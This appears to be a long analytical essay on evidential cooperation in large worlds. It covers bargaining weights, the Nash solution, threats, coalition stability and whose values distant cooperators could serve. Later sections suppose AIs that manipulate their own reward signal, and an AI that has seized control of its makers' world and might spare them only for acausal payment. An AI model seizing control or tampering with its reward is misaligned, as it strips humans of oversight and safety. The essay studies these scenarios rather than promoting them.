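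The researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. It still shows that a developer could change a model's decision theory by accident. An AI's answers may depend on how its training scored groups of copies, in which case a human's choices would be a poor guide to the AI's.

Models can also agree without their choices being correlated. If a model prefers FDT 100 times out of 100, you can predict its next answer without considering your own choice, much as Alice could have predicted a Bob who always cooperates. To find out whether different values weaken the correlation, researchers could train models to pursue different goals and give them unfamiliar problems in which the reasons for and against cooperating are closely balanced. They could then check whether one model's choice helps predict another's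 after controlling for the payoffs, and whether it helps less when their goals differ. The tests so far have used models that companies trained to be helpful assistants, so the results can't separate the effect of a shared way of reasoning from the effect of similar values.

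## Settling the terms without communication

Agents who decide alike still have to work out how much to help one another. In the donation game, everyone has the same two options, so cooperating means the same thing for each player. Distant civilizations want different things and control different resources, so a civilization that helps the others has to work out how much help from them would count as the same choice.

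In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden describes a simple case in which you can pay $1 to give a distant agent $5, and that agent can send you any amount it likes. Each of you thinks that keeping to a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to keep to it. If the deal is for the other agent to send you *x* dollars, you expect to gain 0.5*x* − 1 and it expects to gain 2.5 − *x*. You both gain if *x* is between $2 and $2.50. You would prefer $2.50 and the other agent would prefer $2, but you can't negotiate. Finnveden considers $2.33 the most natural amount because it gives each of you the same expected gain, about 17 cents.

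Finnveden suggests that agents who can't communicate can all use the same procedure. Each agent looks for a set of instructions, one for each agent, that everyone would expect to gain by following, that wastes none of the possible gains, and that divides them fairly. It then follows its own part. This decision doesn't depend on the details of the agent's situation, so it could be evidence that agents in very different situations make it too. Finnveden isn't sure that this works when agents have to guess each other's beliefs, or that a human's rough attempt is evidence about what a far more sophisticated agent does. The procedure also needs a definition of fairness that all the agents would arrive at separately.

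Treutlein therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem, even though the agents never negotiate. He argues that ECL isn't very different from acausal trade in this respect. To know what your choice is evidence of, you have to work out what a similar agent in a different position would do, while that agent tries to work out the same about you.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice controls 10 units of a resource in her universe and Bob controls 5 in his. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, and *x* units spent on it in one universe are worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

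Both can do better, because the first units spent on Bob's goal in Alice's universe are worth more to him than the last units he spends in his own. Suppose they both maximize Alice's utility plus *w* times Bob's. Each then spends *x* units on Bob's goal, stopping when another unit would add just as much to the total if spent on Alice's. At that point √(2*x*) = *w*, so each spends *w*²/2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. Alice gets 15 − *w*² and Bob gets 2*w*. Both are better off than without a deal if *w* is between about 1.58 and 2.24.

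If Alice and Bob choose different weights, they waste resources. Suppose Alice uses the lowest of these weights and Bob the highest. Alice then spends 1.25 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 2.5 on it, which gives her 11.25 and him about 3.82. If they had split the same 3.75 units evenly between the two universes, Alice would still have got 11.25 and Bob 3.87.

Treutlein proves a general version of this. Harsanyi's theorem gives each agent a reason to maximize some weighted sum of everyone's utilities, but the outcome is Pareto optimal only if all of them maximize the same sum. The proof assumes that an agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities from each universe, so it doesn't cover agents who care about average welfare across all universes. It also assumes smoothly diminishing returns, which the earlier example with iron and brass lacked. Any weight on paperclips between one third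 and two thirds led to the same output there, so two agents could use somewhat different weights without wasting anything.

Alice and Bob waste little, and both still do much better than they would without a deal, so agents who can't communicate may not need to choose exactly the same weights. A worse danger is that they choose weights that give someone a reason to stay out of the deal.

### How to choose the weights

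Giving everyone equal weight may not be fair, because the result depends on the parties' units, as it did for the two machines. With the units above, a weight of 1 on each goal gives Alice 14 and Bob 2, which is less than he gets without a deal.

Normalization avoids this by putting utility functions on a common scale before adding them. Range normalization gives each agent's worst possible outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Variance normalization instead scales each agent's utilities so that they are equally spread out across the outcomes. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) defended variance normalization on the grounds that, in a vote where very little is known about the voters, it makes them all equally likely to change which option wins.

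Oesterheld wants weights that give every cooperator the same gain from the compromise. Treutlein objects that equal gains make sense only if the parties share a currency, such as money, that is worth the same to each of them.

The table compares these rules for Alice and Bob, along with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. It omits variance normalization because that also requires a probability for each outcome.

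| Rule | Weight on Bob's goal | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Range normalization | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Equal gains | 2.03 | 10.89 | 4.05 |

The last three rules nearly agree, but the equal-gains rule agrees with the others only because of the units. If Bob's numbers were ten times larger, equal gains would leave Alice with about 12.15 and Bob, on the original scale, with 3.38. Range normalization and the Nash solution would give the same results as before.

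Range normalization works here partly because Alice and Bob each have something to offer. It can fail when one side has nothing, as in Oesterheld's example of a millionaire and a beggar. Suppose the millionaire has $1,000,000, the beggar has no money, and each person's utility is the square root of the money they have. Range normalization scores having nothing as 0 and having the whole million as 1. The sum of their scores is highest when each has $500,000 and scores about 0.71. The millionaire drops from 1 to 0.71 and gets nothing in return. Variance normalization leads to the same split, because each person's possible outcomes mirror the other's. Many people would approve of this split, but the millionaire has no selfish reason to take part.

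A party can lose out even when neither side is rich. In one of Treutlein's examples, a player can give up 1 unit so that a partner gains 3. The partner can do nothing in return, but has a spiteful option that would make the player lose 3 units and the partner lose 1. The partner would never use this option, but it changes the compromise. Without it, giving and not giving would rank equally after normalization. With it, the two players' outcomes have the same range and variance, so normalization leaves their units unchanged, and the compromise requires the player to give up 1 unit for nothing.

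Treutlein concludes that agents should choose an outcome that benefits everyone and work out the weights from it, instead of choosing the weights first and accepting whatever outcome follows.

### The case for the Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution meets this requirement because it considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than without a deal. It also doesn't depend on the units each party uses to measure value. If Bob multiplies all his numbers by ten, every product of gains becomes ten times as large, so the same outcome still has the largest one.

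Treutlein favours it mainly because agents who can't communicate may settle on it independently. He calls it a possible Schelling point, an option people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main railway station.

The Nash solution follows from a few simple conditions. The deal should leave nobody worse off, and no other deal should make one party better off without making another worse off. The terms should not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility or on how the parties are labeled. Only one more condition is needed to single out the Nash solution, and Treutlein finds Lensberg's (1988) version of it especially appealing. It requires that if some parties take their agreed payoffs and leave, the others reach the same terms as before when they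 renegotiate what remains. Models of the bargaining process also lead to the Nash solution. If two parties take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small chance of ending the talks, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as that chance approaches zero.

Treutlein objects to how the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best-known rival to the Nash solution, treats parties who share a goal. Suppose three agents can divide 1 unit of extra value, and two of them want the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so half goes to the shared goal and half to the third agent's. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains, which counts the shared gain twice, so it gives two thirds to the shared goal.

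Agents that don't know who else exists still have to decide what to count. Treutlein follows John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who gave each kind of agent influence in proportion to how common it was expected to be. Splitting one kind into two identical kinds therefore doesn't change the terms.

Treutlein also searched Google Scholar and found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival. He admits that this may be because John Nash is famous and his solution came first. The difference is also evidence only about economists on Earth. Civilizations that had never exchanged ideas could easily choose different solutions, as the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example did.

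Two parties may agree on an outcome and still not know what each should do. Suppose two agents each have 1 unit that is equally useful to both, and they agree that each should end up with 1. They could get there by each keeping their own unit, each giving away half, or swapping. If one gives away everything and the other gives away half, the first ends up with 0.5 and the second with 1.5. Treutlein expects this ambiguity to be rare, because it arises only when the two goals trade off at exactly the same constant rate in both places.

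### What each side would get without a deal

The Nash solution measures gains from the disagreement point, so the terms depend on what would happen without a deal. The obvious disagreement point is the outcome in which every agent serves only its own goal. Nash also considered a version in which each party chooses what it would do if talks failed in order to improve its share of the final agreement.

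Treutlein gives an example that works like a prisoner's dilemma with one extra option. The two players, here called Carol and Dan, get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. Dan can also attack, which gives him 2 and lowers Carol's payoff by 6 compared with his defecting.

If mutual defection is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is for both to cooperate and get 4 each. If Dan can threaten to attack, the disagreement point becomes −3 for Carol and 2 for Dan. The product of their gains is then 7 × 2 = 14 if both cooperate, but about 15.1 if Carol always cooperates and Dan defects three times out of four. On average, Carol gets 2.5 and Dan 4.75. Dan never attacks under this agreement, but Carol still does worse than if neither had ever tried to cooperate.

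Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much in ECL, where nobody can make them, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to reward extortion. But he leaves the question open. An agent that uses bargaining theory to guess what others will do has to decide which version of the theory the others are using, and a civilization like Dan's would prefer the version that counts threats.

### Terms fixed before and after learning one's position

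The disagreement point also depends on when the agents choose their terms. Oesterheld discusses this using the example of a remote-controlled cake maker. In a simple version, a coin toss decides whether you or a stranger gets the remote control. Whoever has it can bake two cakes for themselves or three for the other person, and each of you cares only about the cakes you receive.

Before the toss, each of you can expect an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 cakes if the winner bakes for the loser, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if the winner bakes for themselves. You would both agree to the first rule, which follows from weighting every cake equally. After the toss, the winner has two cakes without a deal and the loser has none. No deal can benefit the winner, so for the terms not to leave the winner worse off, a cake for the winner has to count at least 1.5 times as much as a cake for the loser.

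An updateless agent keeps to the terms it would have chosen before the toss, and Oesterheld argues for deciding this way. Those terms depend on the odds. If your chance of getting the remote was *h*, baking for the other person would give you 3(1 − *h*) cakes on average and baking for yourself would give you 2*h*, so you would have agreed only if *h* was below 60 per cent. Treutlein points out that even an updateless agent starts with some beliefs, and will refuse a compromise if those beliefs lead it to expect a loss.

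In a large world, the two sets of terms can be the same. Suppose there are many such machines, half controlled by people who want chocolate cakes and half by people who want lemon cakes, and everyone cares about cakes everywhere. A person who already has a remote control can then expect to gain by baking for the other side, provided that their choice is good enough evidence about what the others do. The timing still matters if people who want chocolate control nearly all the machines. Like the millionaire, they would give much away only if the terms were fixed in ignorance of their advantage.

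### Why cooperation can be stable without being unique

The usual test for whether agents would keep to an arrangement is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Cooperation between separate universes always fails this test, because each agent would do better by serving only its own goal. However, the test does not account for the evidence that each agent's choice provides about the others' choices.

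Treutlein therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of shared beliefs about how the agents' choices are correlated. Under these beliefs, any choice an agent might make must have an expected payoff, conditional on making it, at least as high as that of every alternative.

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and both players assign 99 per cent probability to mutual cooperation and 1 per cent to mutual defection. Each player then expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting. These expected payoffs stay the same as the 1 per cent shrinks towards zero. In the limit both players certainly cooperate, which is a dependency equilibrium. The limit is necessary because if defection had zero probability, the probability of the other player's action given that you defect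 would be undefined.

Treutlein extends a result of Spohn's to agents who are uncertain about one another's values, showing that any outcome at least as good for every kind of agent as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose everyone believes that if any agent departs from such an outcome, the others will all go back to serving only their own goals. A departing agent can then get no more than it would in the Nash equilibrium, so it has no reason to depart.

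Results like this are called folk theorems, and they tend to allow too many outcomes. In Alice and Bob's case, every weight on Bob's goal from 1.58 to 2.24 produces a dependency equilibrium. Many wasteful arrangements are also dependency equilibria, as is not cooperating at all. Even the deal that Dan gets by threatening Carol is one, because the belief that supports it can be that he attacks if she refuses. The theorem shows that cooperation is consistent with everyone reasoning evidentially, but the agents still need another way to choose among the equilibria.

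It also doesn't show that the beliefs are reasonable. Bob would have to think that if he kept slightly more than his agreed share, Alice would give him nothing, even though she can't see what he does. It might be more natural for him to believe that she would also keep slightly more. Treutlein acknowledges that the agents would need some mechanism, such as repeated dealings or simulations of one another, to arrive at the same beliefs. If their choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria, and nobody cooperates.

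### How doubt reduces the gains

Even good terms may bring little gain if each side thinks the other is rare. In the square-root model described earlier, the gains shrank quickly as the fraction *q* of other agents with the other goal fell. Armstrong called this a "double decrease" because there are fewer partners and each contributes less. The two kinds of agent in that model are in symmetric positions, so the Nash solution selects the same division of resources that produced those gains.

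The double decrease is weaker in Treutlein's logarithmic model, where the benefit to a goal is the logarithm of the resources an agent spends on it, and is zero for anything up to one unit. An agent with *r* units that gives away a share *s* then produces an expected benefit for its own side, if all the others do the same, in proportion to

(1 − *q*) log((1 − *s*)*r*) + *q* log(*sr*).

This is greatest when *s* equals *q*. If one agent in ten has the other goal, each agent gives away 10 per cent of its resources, compared with 1.2 per cent in the square-root model. The gains over no trade are as follows.

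| Fraction with the other goal | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, 100 units | Logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With logarithmic returns and vast resources, a civilization loses almost no value by giving up a tenth of what it has, while the goal that receives it goes from unfulfilled to almost completely fulfilled. Eric Drexler used the word "Paretotopia" for a future like this, in which making a deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share of it. But some goals have no diminishing returns, such as that of a machine that values every paperclip equally, so the value of ECL to civilizations with enormous resources depends partly on whether their goals have logarithmic returns.

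A minority goal can still do well if everyone agrees how rare it is. Suppose three quarters of all agents have one goal, a quarter have another, and everyone knows this. In Treutlein's square-root model, the Nash solution has every agent spend about 85 per cent of its resources on the majority goal and 15 per cent on the minority goal. Supporters of the majority goal gain about 23 per cent, and supporters of the minority goal gain about 55 per cent. The gains in the table fall so quickly because both groups believe they are the majority, so each expects to give more help than it receives.

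### Deals that leave someone out

Even if everyone gains from a compromise, some parties may gain more from one that includes fewer parties. A deal is coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving and cooperating only among themselves.

Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can fail this test. Agents A, B and C can each produce 3 units for themselves. A and B can each instead produce 2.5 units apiece for A and B, or 2 units apiece for all three. C can give A and B at most half a unit each. The Nash solution gives A and B about 4.33 units each and C about 5.67, although C contributes nothing to the others. A and B would get 5 each by cooperating without C.

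In ECL, A and B can leave a group with C without announcing it. Each only has to conclude that agents like the other would rather cooperate without C. But with many possible groups, each agent would have to guess which one the others had in mind, which makes the terms even harder to settle.

This example does have a stable deal, which gives A and B 5 units each and C 3. Treutlein proves that at least one stable deal always exists when each agent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate universes. His proof assumes that the agents outside a group can make any efficient deal, however bad for the group, but can't carry out threats.

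The stable deal may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Suppose that when A and B work separately, each produces 5 units for itself and, as a side effect, 5 for C. C also makes 5 for itself, so it has 15. If A and B work together, they get 8 each, but the side effect disappears and C is left with 5. A deal that gives A and B 6 each and C 17 would make all three better off than they were originally, but A and B would rather have their 8. No arrangement gives A and B 8 each and also gives C its original 15.

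Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using "everyone serves their own goal" as the disagreement point. He suggests starting from what each agent could get if the others made whichever efficient deals were worst for it. C would then start from 5 units instead of 15. This makes a stable deal possible, but an agent can then lose from the spread of cooperation without being entitled to compensation.

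Finnveden describes a similar game in which the players can also pay one another. Two of them can gain $2 each by cooperating in a way that costs a third player $2. If the third player helps too, the total gain for all three rises from $2 to $3, but giving the first two $2 each would still leave the third with a loss. Finnveden's procedure would recommend a deal that benefits everyone, but he expects the first two to exclude the third. The third player might help anyway if doing so is evidence that the others will partly compensate it, reducing its loss to $1.50.

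### When unequal agents have any deal to find

Before agents look for fair terms, they need to know whether any terms would benefit both sides. Finnveden derives a test for this. In his main example, one civilization wants paperclips and lives where it can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip. Another wants staples and lives where both take the same resources to make. Each thinks its own cooperation makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

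If these are the only two agents, no deal benefits both. Suppose the first gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and the second gives up *k* staples to make *k* paperclips. The first gains only if 0.1*k* is more than 1, so *k* must be above 10, but the second gains only if 0.1 × 6 is more than *k*, so *k* must be below 0.6.

Now suppose there are very many civilizations of each kind, in equal numbers, and each one's cooperation also makes others of its own kind 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate. As in the earlier calculations, a paperclip civilization compares the paperclips it expects from the other kind, 0.1*k* per civilization, with those it expects its own kind to give up, 0.2 per civilization. It gains if *k* is above 2. A staple civilization gains if 0.2*k* is less than 0.6, that is, if *k* is below 3. Both sides now benefit from any exchange of six staples for between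 two and three paperclips.

The general test uses two ratios for each kind of agent. The first is its correlation with the other kind divided by its correlation with its own kind. The second is the benefit it can provide divided by what it gives up. A mutually beneficial deal exists if the product of all four ratios is greater than 1 and at least one side can adjust how much it gives. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5.

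The numbers of agents cancel out. If there were ten times as many paperclip civilizations, each staple civilization could make ten times as many paperclips in return. The absolute strength of the correlations doesn't matter either. If all of them were a hundred times weaker, the product would still be 1.5. But a deal can fail if agents are much more correlated with their own kind than with others, as DiGiovanni expects them to be. If each side's correlation with the other were a tenth of its correlation with its own kind, the benefits would have to make up for a factor of 100, and in Finnveden's example they make up for a factor of only six.

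Finnveden's test assumes that all agents of one kind are in the same situation and that everyone knows the relevant numbers, including how common each kind is. He is optimistic that agents could still cooperate despite some variation, but expects the variation to make fair deals harder to find.

In a sequel, *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence* (2023), Finnveden extends the test to agents who can gather evidence about how strongly they are correlated. Suppose the paperclip and staple civilizations have agreed on 2.5 paperclips for six staples, and their estimate of the correlation, 10 percentage points, is the average of two equally likely values, 20 and 0. Without investigating, a paperclip civilization expects to gain 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.05 paperclips for each civilization of either kind. If both sides first learn which value is true and cooperate only if it is 20, the expected gain rises to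 (0.2 × 2.5 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. But they have to reach the same conclusion without communicating. If the paperclip civilizations conclude that the value is 20 and the staple civilizations conclude that it is 0, the paperclip civilizations will make staples and get no paperclips in return.

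## Whose values are included and what the cooperation asks

Fair terms are no use to an agent that nobody can help. Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent has to meet before there is any point in cooperating with it:

1. It cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own acts or feelings.
2. It cares about what happens in regions where other cooperators live.
3. Others can work out what it wants in enough detail to act on it.
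4. Others have the power to give it some of what it wants.
5. The cooperators all do better by serving one another's goals than by each serving only its own.

To help others in return, the agent must also be able to infer and serve their values, or to influence successors who can.

### Who drops out

Acausal cooperation can include someone who wants fewer lies told, no matter by whom, but not someone whose only moral rule is never to lie, because nobody on another planet can keep that rule for them. In a survey Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, only 24 per cent of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, while 44 per cent favoured an ethics of duty or of character. Oesterheld still thinks that most people care at least partly about outcomes, whoever brings them about. People who refuse to kill, for example, usually also want to prevent murders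 by others.

A machine that wants paperclips only in its own galaxy has no reason to cooperate, because it doesn't care about anything a distant partner could do. Human concern also fades with distance. Most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and prefer local causes. Even a weak concern for distant places may be enough to motivate cooperation, though, since nearly all the benefits of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would occur there.

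Others are left out because nobody could guess what they want. For example, if a machine wanted matter arranged to spell out a particular thousand-digit number, no stranger would guess it.

Sometimes others know what an agent wants and still can't provide it. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, an intelligent species whose bodies need slightly different laws of physics from ours. They understand decision theory better than we do, but they care only about non-simulated Namuhs. We can't create or help one, so this skill makes no difference. He also imagines a civilization of brilliant mathematicians who want new and interesting theorems. A theorem counts only once, however many people prove it, and they would find nearly all of ours without us.

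Finally, the two sides may have nothing to gain from cooperating. In another of his examples, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples rule separate universes with 100 tons of steel each. The steel serves both purposes equally well, so one ruler gives up as much as the other gains. Cooperation does harm if production becomes more efficient with scale, for example if output equals the square of the steel used. If each ruler makes only the product they want, the queen makes 100² = 10,000 paperclips and the king makes 10,000 staples. If each divides the steel evenly between the two products, they make only 2 × 50² = 5,000 of each in total.

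An agent whose only goal is to keep the number of paperclips down can't make a deal with the paperclip machine either. Third parties can't help one without harming the other, and if a compromise gives the two goals equal weight, they cancel out. The two could cooperate only if each also wanted something else. If both valued art, for example, one could stop making paperclips, the other could stop destroying them, and both could use the resources for art.

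Oesterheld expects such pure conflicts to be rare, because most resources suit one goal better than another and many goals are compatible. He also doubts that specialization will often make cooperation pointless, since money and influence are useful for almost any goal. But he concedes that we know far more about what other humans want than about what distant agents do, which is a reason to specialize in human goals.

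### Guessing what distant agents want

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because an agent that got nearly all of them right but missed one might produce a worthless future. In his example, a mind that had every human value but never got bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. If alien values are equally fragile, a civilization that tries to promote them but misses one may achieve nothing.

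Oesterheld agrees that values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky overstates how fragile they are. He would much prefer a universe of repetitive happiness to one full of suffering, although he admits this may reflect his own priorities. He also points out that an AI's designers need it to serve one particular species or group, while a cooperator only needs to benefit some of the other cooperators and doesn't have to know which.

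How much easier this makes the task depends on how values are distributed. A near miss helps someone else if values fill a region fairly evenly, but it helps nobody if they form small clusters with nothing in between. On Earth, many people hold the moral views of the Bible or those of the Quran, but few hold an even mixture. Oesterheld suspects that this gap is partly an accident of history. A large enough multiverse contains civilizations with such mixtures, including one whose Bible requires fasting during Ramadan. This makes the even distribution more plausible for variations on human values, but it is little evidence about species whose values don't resemble ours.

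A cooperator can also ignore much of what others want, because only their wishes about faraway places matter. Someone may favour legal cannabis and still be upset if their daughter smokes it, but a distant civilization has no effect on anyone's daughter. Psychologists who study construal level theory find that people think about distant things more abstractly, focusing on central features more than details. Wishes about distant places should therefore be easier to guess and less fragile. Oesterheld expects other species that build civilizations to think about distant things in the same way, because planning and large societies require abstract thought.

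Oesterheld cites a 2013 study by Paul Bain and colleagues as a first clue to what these wishes are. Participants imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or a larger share of atheists. The belief that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted support for it. Expected effects on crime, poverty, technology and the economy mattered only in a few contexts or not at all. The study is weak evidence about aliens. Oesterheld also warns that participants may have treated a caring society as a sign of happiness, which the study didn't measure, and that findings in social psychology often fail to replicate.

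A more general method is to reason from evolution, since nearly all agents either evolved or descend from something that did. A tendency to hold grudges is useful only to animals that live in groups and can remember who wronged them. Any species that builds a civilization probably meets both conditions, so grudges may be common in the universe, and so may concern for those who can return a favour. Culture then selects among the values that biology allows. Oesterheld proposes asking of each human value whether these processes would favour it elsewhere or whether it is a local accident. He recognizes the danger of inventing a plausible story for every human trait. With only one civilization to observe, it is hard to see how anyone could test such a story.

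The values that matter most are those of agents who cooperate, and they may be unusual. In surveys of the LessWrong community in 2012 and 2013, respondents who would take one box in Newcomb's problem outnumbered those who would take both by about ten to one. Members were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But they may not represent even later cooperators on Earth. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who had rare technical skills and were soon outnumbered by people who would never have used the computers of that time.

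Even if we knew another mind completely, we would still have to decide which of its wishes to grant. Suppose a thirsty woman asks Steve for his glass of water, not knowing that it is poisoned. Steve should refuse, because she would not want it if she knew. One could try to correct other people's moral views in the same way. Oesterheld thinks many environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they considered how much wild animals suffer, but they might reply that he would want nature left alone if he spent more time enjoying its beauty. He concludes that we should correct people's values only in ways they would accept, but he sees no practical way to find out what distant agents would accept.

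### The values of artificial minds

Many of the most powerful distant agents may be AIs, whose values are even harder to predict. According to Oesterheld's *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, an AI's goals depend on both what its makers want and what they are technically able to build. If it is hard to give an AI a complete set of values, many civilizations will settle for a simplified version or fail altogether. An AI that learned to manipulate its own reward signal might care about nothing else. It would then drop out of the cooperation for the same reason as the machine that cares only about its own galaxy.

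Oesterheld favours cooperating with AIs, even though their decisions may correlate less with ours than those of evolved minds do. One objection is that a superintelligence would know too much to have a reason to help us. He replies that it will probably learn about superrationality before it can forecast how many humans cooperate, and should commit to cooperating at that point. That order is not guaranteed, because an AI trained on its makers' writings could learn about decision theory and its makers' habits at the same time.

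### What ignorance leaves to do

Several people told Oesterheld that we know so little about distant values that we should just serve our own. He answers that we don't know how common our own values are either. Anyone can find other value systems on Earth with about as many supporters as their own, and has no reason to assume that theirs is the one that is common elsewhere.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because ignorance still lowers the value of helping others. Suppose you can do 10 units of good for your own goal or 30 for another. You think there is a 50% chance that the other goal is as common among cooperators as yours and a 50% chance that it has no supporters. Helping it is then worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 units to the compromise, so it is the better choice. If the chance that it is as common as yours were below one third, serving your own goal would be better.

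Ignorance matters less for goals that many agents share. Suppose ten nations each give 30 per cent of their concern to reducing violence and 70 per cent to their own glory. Each nation, acting alone, would pursue its own glory. Under a compromise that counts all ten equally, a unit of progress against violence is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3, while a unit of one nation's glory is worth only 0.7. All ten would therefore do better to work against violence, and an outsider could help them without knowing who they are.

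Oesterheld points out some limits to this argument. An agent that cares only about its nation's glory loses from such a compromise. Others may care only about their own affairs until these reach a satisfactory level. He also notes that many local loyalties have about as many opponents as supporters, so it isn't clear that the compromise favours them.

People can contribute to acausal cooperation without knowing what distant civilizations value. They can research the subject, or try to ensure that later and wiser agents cooperate once they know more. This ignorance does mean that most of the work falls to those later agents.

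### Whether the pact is the moral law

Broadly shared concerns such as reducing violence sound like ordinary morality. Alexander goes much further in *The Hour I First Believed*, arguing that the universal pact will maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join if its members don't discount the weak. He calls this the moral law, at least according to utilitarians and probably also according to those who base morality on agreement.

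Oesterheld observes that a compromise normally gives a billionaire's interests orders of magnitude more weight than a beggar's, which most people would consider unethical. The weights become more equal only if the strong are updateless.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a draft discussion of how humans might put Oesterheld's idea into practice, raises the problem that anyone deciding whether to be updateless about a compromise probably already has some idea of whether their own values would benefit. If you commit because you expect to benefit, your choice is no evidence that those who expect to lose will commit too.

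Under ECL, you gain nothing by helping agents who never cooperate. Every cooperator can safely exclude them, because the exclusion will never apply to a cooperator. Oesterheld gives the example of Alice, who follows CDT and would defect even against her own copy. A rule that served only cooperators would ignore her suffering, along with that of young children and animals. Oesterheld rejects such a rule as an account of who matters morally.

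Alexander gives three reasons why the merged superintelligence would still care about mortals. Some of its members inherited altruistic values from the species that built them. A mortal species may one day build a superintelligence that joins the pact and wants its makers to have been treated well. Mortals might also become provisional members by doing the pact's will in places it can't reach, in return for help elsewhere. But a deer can't build a superintelligence or follow the pact's instructions, so it depends on others' altruism.

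That altruism may have little influence. Suppose members with 5 per cent of the weight care about animals, and some act would spare animals 100 units of suffering but deprive each of the remaining members of 10 units of what they want. Under the compromise, the benefit counts for 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the loss for 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the act is ruled out. A utilitarian who counted the animals directly might well accept it.

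Members of the pact also help each other pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. Oesterheld imagines a donation game in which twenty sadists win hours of torturing a slave. With the numbers used earlier, each gets 38 hours if all cooperate and 5 if all defect. Superrational players would cooperate, although it would be far better if they all defected. A utilitarian would count the slaves' suffering, but under the pact it counts only if the slaves are members or enough members care about them.

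Another objection is that cooperating for your own benefit isn't moral. Oesterheld compares someone who does this to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. Nobody would conclude that she had derived Catholic ethics from selfishness. This is a good objection to calling ECL a foundation for morality, but it is weaker against Alexander's superintelligences, because they rewrite their goals when they merge. Afterward they want to promote the combined values for their own sake, whatever their reason for joining.

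Alexander's conclusion therefore holds only if the members are updateless about their power and enough of them care about those who can't bargain. Otherwise, the pact resembles a treaty among the powerful, under which outsiders fare only as well as some members want.

### Norms in place of trades

Distant civilizations might find it easier to agree on norms than to merge their goals. On a view called acausal normalcy, a civilization should ask which rules almost any civilization would accept after reflection, instead of bargaining with one partner at a time. It can reason about a general rule without simulating anyone, and following the rule satisfies many other civilizations at once.

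The leading candidate is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent before crossing them. A boundary can be a cell membrane, a person's skin, the walls of a home or the border of a state. A rule against entering someone's home without permission seems more likely to arise in other civilizations than a rule about following current fashions, because every living thing needs some separation from its surroundings. Few would support a rule that species should cease to exist, since most existing species want to continue.

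Such norms would require less of strong civilizations than Alexander's pact does. A civilization could respect its neighbours' borders while still making paperclips at home. The norms would also protect a weak species that has nothing to trade. If much stronger civilizations already followed them, a newcomer might have a further reason to follow them too.

But needing a boundary doesn't give an agent a reason to respect anyone else's. A predator needs its own skin but survives by piercing the skin of other animals. Civilizations that expand without asking may also come to control more of the universe than those that wait for consent, which would give their preferences more weight in any agreement based on power. The view also doesn't imply that an AI would discover these norms and obey them automatically. Humans have long known many of them and still often violate them.

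### Whether a powerful AI would spare a weaker species

The hardest case is an AI that has taken over its makers' world, wants something they consider worthless, and has nothing to fear from them. Its makers have nothing to offer it, so a superintelligence in another universe would have to give it something it wants in exchange for sparing them, as in Alexander's trade. Whether they survive depends on how much the AI gives up by sparing them and on how many agents elsewhere are willing to make that trade.

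Suppose a fraction *s* of civilizations each build a superintelligence that shares their values and wants to protect other civilizations (a protector), while the rest each lose control to an AI with alien goals. Suppose also that all these worlds have equal resources, that those resources are equally useful for every goal, and that an AI with alien goals uses a share *c* of its resources by sparing its makers. There are (1 − *s*)/*s* such AIs for every protector, so compensating all of them takes a share *c*(1 − *s*)/*s* of each protector's resources.

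| Fraction of civilizations that build a protector | Payment if sparing takes a billionth of an AI's resources | Payment if sparing takes a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | One billionth | One millionth |
| 1 in 100 | 99 billionths | 99 millionths |
| 1 in a million | About 0.1% | Nearly everything |

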